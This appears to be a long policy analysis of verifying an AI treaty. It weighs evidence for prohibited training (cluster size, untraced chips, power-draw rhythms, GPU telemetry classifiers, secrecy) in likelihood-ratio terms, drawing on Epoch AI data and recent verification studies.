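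North Korea and Iraq show how hard it can be to interpret a real refusal of inspection. In 1993 North Korea kept the IAEA out of two sites at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, saying they were military. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq during the 1990s, and many governments concluded that he was hiding weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, he feared that the inspectors would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles.

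The IAEA already had evidence besides North Korea's refusal. The plutonium samples didn't match what the government had declared, and that discrepancy needed explaining.

If inspectors offer a narrow check that protects an owner's secrets, an honest owner loses its main reason to refuse, so refusing becomes stronger evidence against it, as in the third row of the table. Baker and colleagues describe clusters, secured by both sides, that could examine a developer's models and data and release only a pass or a fail. But both sides have to trust the equipment. An honest government that suspects the check has a hidden channel for spying still has a reason to refuse, so its refusal is weaker evidence, as in the second row.

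The rules also determine whether a country must openly refuse an inspection to prevent it. Under the institute's draft, a suspected site must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after a council has unanimously approved the inspection. At first that council would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory by voting against it, which the draft doesn't treat as a breach. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in each country, so visiting the 1,000 unregistered buildings in the earlier example would take 50 years if they were all in one country.

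### Exemptions for permitted military work

Armed forces would probably press for an exemption from the duty to declare. In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,900 civilian sites belonged to government bodies doing permitted but confidential work. If those 60 legally stay off the register, along with the 18 or so companies that forget, the probability that an unregistered site is doing prohibited work drops from 76% to about 43%. The exempt sites would also be an obvious place for a government that wanted to cheat to put prohibited work.

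Nuclear safeguards have a similar gap. A state may remove nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, provided it notifies the IAEA, because the rules forbid nuclear explosives but not all military uses.

Scher and colleagues would still require military clusters above the limit to be declared, but would let their owners ask for more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. This is better than a full exemption because an undeclared cluster would remain a breach, whoever owned it. However, declared military sites could become the least closely checked, and a rational violator would then use them.

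Some armed forces may refuse to reveal even where their chips are. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of putting clusters in containers with monitoring equipment. Their owners could move the containers to secret locations, and inspectors would learn what the chips were doing without learning where they were. The idea still needs research.

### The secrets that reassurance exposes

Daley doubts that disclosure will be a small burden for honest governments. His example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963, when instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could have helped settle doubtful cases, but they could also have spied. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests. The treaty also fitted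 the rules to the evidence, but it let both countries go on testing underground for decades.

He expects even dull compliance reports on AI to reveal a lot. A series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. In the model above, this raises *d*, the cost of declaring, for both honest and dishonest governments.

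Domestic politics can add to the pressure for access, because opponents of the agreement can cite any remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side emphasised the assumptions that suited it.

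Daley calls his remedy filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley would also have experts from both sides test proposed ways of cheating under agreed assumptions, so that opponents can't treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement won't work. A group of scientists did such joint work on nuclear tests for two decades before the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted many of the group's ideas. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

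Pass-or-fail checks provide some filterability. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information, so 10,000 answers reveal at most 1.25 kilobytes, which is far too little to steal a large model whose files can fill terabytes. But the secrets that worry Daley are much smaller. The date a country will finish a training run, for example, fits in a few dozen bits. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and considers it unproven that any such system would withstand a determined state.

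Even a system that leaked nothing would need states willing to join. Daley's argument assumes that both governments value early warning of what the other is doing. A state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give its rival that warning, and may not sign. Its data centres would then be missing from the register, whatever their purpose.

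## What a large computing cluster shows

Even without a register, an outside analyst can often tell how big a data centre is. Here, a "large" cluster has at least 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, about half the average for the 13 big American data centres that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described. A violator planning a very large training run would probably want such a cluster, but so would most of the companies that build the most capable models.

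### Who owns the large clusters

Epoch AI's researchers estimate the size of the sites in their public database, *AI Data Centers*, from building permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. In late November 2026 the database covered 99 sites, and companies owned the five largest.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
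| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The estimate is rough because the underlying survey covered only 10–20% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*. But a separate count by Epoch AI also found a large private-sector share, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owning 71% of capacity at the end of 2025.

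*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted more government-backed infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Companies usually own the sites even when a government sponsors them, so ownership doesn't clearly separate state work from private work.

The database of 99 sites covers about 46% of world capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI's researchers find sites mostly through announcements, news reports and earlier research, so they would tend to miss a site whose owner kept quiet about it. This makes the database a reasonable guide to civilian clusters but a poor guide to prohibited ones. Individual estimates can also be far off. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, according to its *AI data centers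 updates*.

These data give a rough lower bound on how often civilian frontier developers have large clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Four of them use a site in the table, counting OpenAI, which rents from Oracle at Abilene, and Anthropic, which rents from Amazon at New Carlisle. Google has about 500 megawatts of AI capacity around Columbus, Ohio, according to an estimate cited in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. That is enough for several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

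All five have access to a large cluster. If a share *c* of civilian frontier developers had such access, the chance of finding it in all five would be *c*⁵, which is below 5% when *c* is under about 0.55. This calculation treats the five as a random sample, but they are the industry's leaders. Including smaller developers, and Chinese developers short of chips, would lower the share.

### Two comparisons

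An analyst can use 55% as the lower bound to estimate a likelihood ratio for each of two questions about a large cluster. The other percentages below are guesses.

| Comparison | Chance of a large cluster under the first hypothesis | Chance under the second | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI work or no AI work | 55–100% | 0.1–1% | 55 to 1,000 |
| Prohibited or civilian frontier work | 50–100% | 55–100% | 0.5 to 1.8 |

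The first row applies to organisations rich enough to build such a site, when the analyst knows that the building is full of AI chips. Some owners use these chips for work unrelated to AI, but few would need 100,000 of them. The lowest figure for prohibited work in the second row allows for violators who keep their clusters small to avoid attention.

Starting from 5%, the first ratio raises the probability of frontier work to between 74% and 98%. The second leaves the probability of prohibited work between about 3% and 9%. Someone who calls a huge cluster "strong evidence" may well be right that it indicates frontier work, but may then be just as confident, without justification, that it indicates prohibited work.

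Cooling towers can also help identify a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, with large cooling towers beside it. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The likelihood ratio for a data centre against an ordinary building, given a cooling tower at a building this small, could therefore be as high as 33. But prohibited chips give off as much heat as civilian ones, so the towers don't show what the chips are for.

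Even the first ratio is lower if the alternative is ordinary AI work rather than no AI work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Companies use much of the rest to choose advertisements, run other products and serve cloud customers.

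The case for treating a cluster's size as suspicious is strongest where chips are scarce. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and is too small to count as "large" as defined here. If only a quarter of Chinese civilian developers had a large cluster, the ratio could be as high as 4. But a Chinese violator would face the same shortage, so the ratio would approach 4 only if the state reserved its best chips for the forbidden project.

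A ban on large training runs would not make every large cluster suspect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would still let companies run existing models for their customers, which can require many chips. An inspector would have to measure that work to distinguish it from training.

### Why a missing cluster can count for more

Suppose that 98% of projects doing prohibited large-scale training have a large cluster, and so do 80% of civilian frontier developers. Finding a cluster has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability of prohibited work from 5% to about 6%. Establishing that there is no cluster has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 divided by 0.20, or 0.1, which lowers the probability from 5% to about 0.5%.

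The two results are so unequal because a large cluster is nearly indispensable for the prohibited training and merely common among civilians.

How necessary the cluster is depends on the rule's limit for a training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations, while two other proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set the limit at 10^27. The table shows how long a cluster would need to reach each limit if every H100-equivalent did 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its peak rate.

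| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Under the higher limit, a project without a large cluster would probably take too long to be useful. Under the lower one, 1,000 H100-equivalents would be plenty, so the absence of a large cluster is hardly reassuring. Small sites are also much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a program that classified satellite pictures recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

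The analyst also has to distinguish a cluster that doesn't exist from one that nobody has found. Suppose, as before, that 80% of civilian developers and 98% of violators have a large cluster, but searchers find 95% of the civilian clusters and only 50% of the prohibited ones, because violators hide theirs. Searchers would find no cluster for 24% of civilian developers and 51% of violators. Finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and would *raise* the probability of prohibited work from 5% to about 10%. An organisation that is obviously building frontier models but has no visible source of computing power deserves a closer look.

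A developer may have an innocent reason for using a cluster that isn't in its own name. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so searching only for clusters in their own names would miss most of their capacity.

### Cheaper and more scattered training

The absence of a large cluster becomes less reassuring as violators find ways to train capable models without one. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data quickly make models more capable for the same amount of computation. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, only a few times their proposed limit.

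Suppose the computation needed for a dangerous ability fell by a factor of three each year (an invented rate). A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 11,000 in two years. Civilian companies would probably keep buying large clusters to serve their customers. If the share of violators with a large cluster fell from 98% to 80% as a result, matching the civilian share, the likelihood ratio for lacking one would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the lack of a large cluster would no longer help an analyst judge intent.

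A limit on the number of operations would still forbid the same runs, so this argument mostly applies to rules aimed at dangerous abilities. It also matters to negotiators who repeatedly lower such a limit as methods improve, because each reduction means more small sites could exceed it.

Violators could also split a large cluster across several sites. Google trained Gemini 1.0 at more than one site, and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggests that other developers may do the same because bringing enough power to one location is hard. A violator with ten sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each would have as many chips as a large cluster, but no single site would meet the definition used here. Slow connections between the sites would probably delay the violator somewhat. The analyst therefore has to estimate the project's total capacity, which a site-by-site search for big buildings won't provide.

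### Chips without a known owner

Another way to estimate total capacity is to start with the chips sold and subtract those with a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. The paper calls these units chips, but Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

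"Untraced" here mostly means that nobody has matched the chips to a named company. The Chinese share belongs to companies based in China and isn't necessarily government property or secret. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates, smaller cloud companies may own most of the other Nvidia chips, and some belong to government-sponsored projects. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

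That million is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and it is high enough to be worrying. A cluster that size would be about two-thirds as big as Colossus 2 and could perform 10^27 operations in 12 days.

The bound is also no more precise than the records behind it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes an April 2026 correction that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the "Other" category because the researchers hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's chips. The correction was about as large as the amount the paper leaves unaccounted for. Chips also take time to install. An estimated 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, compared with about 20 million sold, so some 4 million may simply have been waiting for a building or a power connection.

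Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that computing capacity equivalent to 660,000 H100s was smuggled to China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

The lack of a traced owner is weak evidence that a particular batch of chips is doing prohibited work. If almost all of the world's chips do permitted work, about 22% of civilian chips are untraced too, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 4.5. If further tracing cut the number of untraced chips to 1 million, or 5% of the total, the limit would rise to 20. Tracing more civilian chips would therefore make a missing owner stronger evidence, even if it found no violators.

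Identifying who owns the chips doesn't show that their use is harmless, either, because someone else may be using them. Oracle owns the hardware at Abilene and OpenAI uses it, and a government could rent capacity in the same way. According to Epoch AI, the arrangement between owner and user at a given site is often secret.

### Details that might separate better than size

A cluster's unusual location could be much stronger evidence of intent than its size. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling seem manageable, but maintenance would be very difficult because nobody can repair a sealed capsule until a ship lifts it out. Even on a smaller cluster of 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training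 one of its Llama 3 models.

Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site of this size would make sense only for an owner who cared more about concealment than efficiency. This doesn't apply to small underwater data centres, which a Chinese company already runs commercially. Suppose 1% of violators and 0.01% of civilian developers would build a frontier-scale underwater site. Finding one would then have a likelihood ratio of 100, and finding none would have a ratio of 0.99. The researchers think a violator would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised building on land.

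A private power supply is far less informative. Developers often install their own generators to open sooner. xAI ran its first Colossus cluster on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough electricity. A violator also has a reason to stay out of a utility's records, so the likelihood ratio may be slightly above 1.

Chip type probably reflects export controls more than the cluster's purpose. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable. A site full of Huawei chips may therefore belong to a company that couldn't buy anything better. Huawei's Wuhu site contains both Huawei chips and Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

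A lack of customer traffic looks like stronger evidence of a violation, since most companies with large clusters have products to run. Tesla is an innocent exception. It had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, according to Epoch AI, but its driving software runs mostly on computers inside the cars. If 10–20% of civilian large clusters and half of prohibited ones had little customer traffic, the likelihood ratio would be between 2.5 and 5. Those percentages are guesses, and violators could lower the ratio by taking on real customers.

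### The data that would settle the ratio

A better estimate of the civilian rate would need data on the largest cluster each frontier developer uses, whoever owns it. The Chip Users explorer is a start, covering five developers. Extending it to smaller and Chinese companies would show whether the rate is closer to 55% or 100%, and whether it differs between countries. Researchers would have to count every frontier developer, because estimating a rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points from a sample would take about 60 developers, which is probably more than exist at the frontier.

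The rate among violators is harder to estimate because there are no confirmed cases to count. Governments know how large their own classified clusters are and could compare them with civilian ones without publishing the figures. They could also ask several teams of engineers to plan a violation of a particular rule using the smallest cluster the engineers think would work.

The engineers' answers would matter most for interpreting the absence of a large cluster. If at least 55% of civilian developers have large clusters, the ratio for having one can't exceed about 1.8, even if every violator has one. But if 80% of civilian developers have them, the ratio for lacking one is 0.1 if 2% of violators can do without one and 1 if 20% can.

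## What measurements of a cluster's workload show

A cluster's size barely helps an analyst distinguish prohibited from civilian frontier work, so several researchers have asked whether instruments that detect what the chips are doing would help more. So far they have mostly tried to distinguish training from inference. During training, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how to adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model, make the adjustments and move on to the next batch. Inference means running the finished model, usually to answer users' requests, without changing those numbers.

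Scher and colleagues have drafted rules that restrict large training runs but not inference. Under rules like these, an owner could try to hide a forbidden run by claiming that the cluster was only serving customers.

### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run divides each batch among thousands of chips. The chips draw high power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. None can start the next batch until the exchange is finished, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls, often about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, describes clusters that may drop 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds.

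Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users send requests at different times and the software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones. Its power use still fluctuates, perhaps a lot, but not at regular intervals.

### From a detection rate to a likelihood ratio

In October 2026, Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the regular pattern of power use that training produces. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulated five-minute recordings because the researchers had none from a real facility. In each recording, one main job took 90% of the computing power while eight small training jobs ran in the background. The main job was training in 200 recordings and inference in another 200.

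The frequency of the power swings in a real run drifts because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and searches for gravitational waves. It cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power swings at each frequency, and looks for a strong swing whose frequency changes only gradually.

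With its threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 2 of the 200 innocent recordings (1%), the test caught every training run whose rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of those whose rhythm drifted most. A simpler test that looked for one fixed pace caught 98% of the steadiest runs but only 23% of the moderately drifting ones.

At the lowest detection rate, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.96 divided by 0.01, or 96. Suppose a rule forbids large training runs at a site, and the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that one is under way. An alarm raises that chance to about 83%. Five minutes without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.04 divided by 0.99, or about 0.04, which lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.2%. In the simulation, at least, the meter can provide strong evidence of either compliance or a violation, which few of the signs discussed so far can do.

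The ratio of 96 is imprecise because it depends on only 2 false alarms in 200 recordings. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%, which would put the ratio between about 350 and 27. Even a ratio of 27 would raise the probability from 5% to about 59%.

### Three false alarms a day

An inspector would presumably leave the meter running for months, so false alarms would add up even at a rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. The 1,900 civilian sites in the earlier example would together set off nearly 5,500 a day.

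About 94% of honest sites would set off the alarm at least once in a day. If the inspector reported only that the alarm had gone off at some point on Tuesday, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, making the report evidence as weak as the fence.

The number of alarms is far more informative, since a site that trained openly all day would set off about 276. But the inspector can't multiply the ratio of 96 by itself for each alarm, because the periods are not independent. One piece of equipment with a regular cycle could cause every alarm that day.

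Kimpson and his co-authors therefore also tested whole runs, limiting the chance of a false alarm over the entire monitoring period to 0.1%. Their method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets at fair odds that the site is training. The program compares each five-minute score with 5,000 simulated scores from innocent work. The highest possible score multiplies the gambler's money by about 35, and the lowest halves it. The alarm goes off only if the total passes $1,000.

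A gambler betting at fair odds has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever turning $1 into $1,000. An honest site therefore has at most that chance of ever setting off the alarm, provided its scores behave like independent draws from the simulated ones. Two top scores in a row would set off the alarm, so the method could still catch an obvious training run within ten minutes.

In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test gave 3 false alarms, a rate of 0.15%, which is close enough to the intended rate. If inspectors restarted the test every morning at 1,900 civilian sites, a 0.1% rate would produce about two false alarms a day, which a small staff could investigate.

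### What an accuracy figure leaves out

The other two studies measured real chips, though not whole data centres. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted recordings of models that were not in its training data into training, inference and non-AI work, and got 97% of them right. Training was particularly recognisable because the chip draws less power when it updates the model than during the calculations before the update.

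An analyst cannot turn that 97% accuracy into a likelihood ratio, which requires the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Accuracy combines the two in proportions that depend on how many recordings the researchers made of each kind of workload. Training made up 510 of the 930 recordings, so a classifier that labelled every recording "training" would score 55% and provide no evidence. Among the 2,000 data centres in the earlier example, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate.

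An accuracy of 97% means about 28 errors. The table below is based on the assumption that the classifier recognised all the non-AI work and that its only errors were confusing training with inference.

| How the 28 errors fall | Training recordings flagged (of 510) | Inference recordings flagged (of 170) | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are missed training | 482 | 0 | Too high to estimate |
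| Half of each | 496 | 14 | 12 |
| All are false alarms | 510 | 28 | 6 |

All three rows have the same accuracy. In the last row, an alarm would raise the probability of training from 5% to only about 24%.

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* described a classifier that distinguishes training from other work. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. The study covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, in machines with up to eight chips. The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. An analyst needs both rates to judge how strongly an alarm indicates training, and here they give a likelihood ratio of about 32.

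The June classifier's likelihood ratio is a third of the October figure, even though it caught a larger share of training, because its false-alarm rate is three times as high. That matters far more than a few extra percentage points of detection. Users can move the threshold to suit their needs, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, so the same classifier can have many likelihood ratios. A regulator might accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would want to avoid bothering its customers.

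The method also needs trustworthy readings. The chip's owner controls the software that reports them, so the method would need tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't exist yet, whereas an inspector could own a clamp or a meter. In all three studies, disguising the training made it harder to detect but required extra time or computation from the operator.

### Missing rhythms and innocent ones

None of these researchers measured a working data centre from outside. The October simulation takes its model of training from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Ko and Zhu based the model on published measurements but couldn't check it against facility-scale data, because companies keep those private. Kimpson and his co-authors built the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. The lack of real data weakens the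 most important part of the simulation, because the false-alarm rate depends on how honest sites behave.

Power swings may also repeat more slowly in real training than in simulated training. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of working clusters whose power swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. The October detector searched only for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long, so it would need to search a wider range to cover them all.

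Some honest companies remove the rhythm because large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 chips where smoothing software eliminated the power pulses that training produces. Smoothing weakens silence as evidence against training much more than it weakens an alarm as evidence for it. If 30% of training sites used smoothing for ordinary engineering reasons, an alarm would still have a likelihood ratio of about 68, but the ratio for silence would rise from 0.04 to about 0.33. Five quiet minutes would then lower a 5% probability of training only to about 1.7%, instead of 0.2%.

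Workloads that do not train a model can have a cycle similar to training. Kimpson and his co-authors simulated five such loads, including a power-management loop in the hardware and user requests that arrive in regular waves. Each of the three methods they tried for classifying the recordings flagged all five loads at least 97% of the time. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for training against these particular alternatives.

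If 5% of honest sites had such a load, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 6%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 96 to about 17. Watching for longer would not help, because a power-management loop, unlike most random false alarms, may well recur all day and trigger the day-long test too. About 5% of honest sites would then fail that test instead of 0.1%, which would limit its likelihood ratio to about 20. Inspectors could instead list each site's regular loads in advance, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference in their own instruments.

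A classifier can also fail on ordinary inference. A November follow-up, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same model of chip. When the chip was only processing users' prompts, one classifier wrongly flagged 2.4% of the recordings as training, and the other flagged all of them. The 97% accuracy did not predict these errors, even though Gargiulo and Kulp had tested on models that the classifier had never seen.

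### What an alarm proves

Suppose the engineers solve all these problems and an alarm reliably indicates training. Whether it indicates *prohibited* work depends on the rule. If a share *t* of some group of sites is training, then with the October rates the chance of an alarm at a site in that group is

P(alarm) = 0.96·*t* + 0.01·(1 − *t*).

The table applies this to four possible rules. The shares are invented, and the last column starts from the usual 5%.

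| What the rule forbids | Compliant sites that are training | Violators that are training | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of prohibited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any large training run at the site | 0% | 100% | 96 | 83% |
| Training runs above a size limit | 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 15% |
| AI work on certain weapons | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 7% |
| Using finished models to choose targets | 50% | 20% | 0.41 | 2% |

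The instrument is equally good in every row. In the last row, an alarm is evidence against prohibited work, because someone using a finished model has less need to train one.

A meter that measured the amount of computation would help enforce the limit on the size of training runs. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly constrain how much computation could be hidden. At a site where some training is allowed, an alarm could show that training was happening, but inspectors would still need another way to tell whether the run was too big.

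Better meters would hardly help with the weapons rule. A model trained to recognise tumours and one trained to recognise tanks can use the same software and arithmetic, so their power use can follow the same pattern. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their readings reveal nothing about a model's data or contents, because this makes companies more likely to accept the monitoring. But the data and contents are also the best evidence of what a model is for.

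Even the line between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that succeed. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that writing the attempts took 49% of the time in one training setup and 58% in another, and that this step used the same kind of software that serves customers. The three studies mostly examined more conventional training, so their detection rates may not carry over. A rule would also have to state whether writing the attempts counts as training, especially if it happens at a different site from the learning.

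Kimpson's November study avoids some of these difficulties by testing whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training. It also wrongly flagged 0.6% of the periods of text generation, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 167 for training over text generation.

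But an alarm means only that the work is undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, so it can't distinguish secret training from an unreported physics calculation. The monitor also needs a complete set of recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for nearly all of the time the chip sat idle, so a company that serves many models would have to record every kind of work it does. The test was also small. The monitor raised no alarms during 28 minutes of text generation, but that is too short a period to rule out six false alarms an hour.

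Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry before any accusation. Even where undeclared work is itself a breach, inspectors would still have to look at the training data or ask who ordered the work to find out whether someone was building a forbidden weapon.

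## What secrecy shows

An AI developer's refusal to tell inspectors what data it trains on, or who ordered the work, is weak evidence of guilt. A violator would want to keep its work quiet, but most civilian developers also keep quiet about their sites and methods. If no agreement requires them to answer, they break no promise by staying silent, whereas refusing an inspection that a treaty requires would break one.

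### How much civilian developers hide

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main models and their practices. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the finished models. These topics cover much of what an analyst would want to know.

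Scores fell partly because the test was harder, since 55 of the 100 items were new and only 9 were unchanged. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but gave no such figure in 2025. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a run of that size would need approval, so inspectors would depend on this number.

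Without the three top scorers, the average was about 30. If an analyst counts the other ten companies as secretive, the civilian rate of secrecy is 77% (10 of 13), so the likelihood ratio for secrecy can't exceed 1.3.

Data centre builders are secretive too, and often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. Eric Bonds and his student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre, and 25 of the 31 had at least one such agreement, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Uphaus reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the agreements around Fredericksburg often cover a project's size and its energy and water demand, and sometimes the company's name.

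The Virginia figure of 81% is the share of localities with NDAs, and the share of projects with them could be much lower. If every locality had three projects, each with an independent 42% chance of an NDA, about 81% of localities would have at least one NDA. Project counts elsewhere fall between 42% and 81%. Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* found NDAs in four of seven major projects, and some secrecy in the other three. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed over 30 proposals in 14 states and found NDAs in a majority.

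A reasonable range for civilian projects is therefore 40–80%. Nobody knows the rate for prohibited projects, but 90–100% seems a fair guess, since a violator has every reason to ask for the same secrecy as honest builders. The likelihood ratio for secrecy in general is then between about 1.1 and 2.5, which raises the probability of prohibited work from 5% to between 6% and 12%. This assumes that American practice is typical, which it may not be. In a country where the state can order officials to keep quiet, a builder may not need an NDA.

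### Why they hide it

Many of the reasons for secrecy are mundane. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* quotes a Visa data centre director as saying that land prices rise steeply once the seller knows who is buying. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), Wes Cummins, who runs the data centre developer Applied Digital, gave securities law as his main reason. News of a new campus can move a listed company's share price, so an official who trades on it may break insider-trading rules without realising.

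Companies also have to worry about spies, the subject of the July 2026 congressional hearing that DiMolfetta covered. In separate written testimony, David Feith argued that Chinese intelligence has every reason to target private AI laboratories and data centres because they now hold so much strategic technology.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, explains why developers guard their methods as well as their models. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who stole the latest techniques could save years of work. A company can lock a finished model's files on a few servers, but an employee can give away a technique in casual conversation. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, or letting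 each employee see only part of the work.

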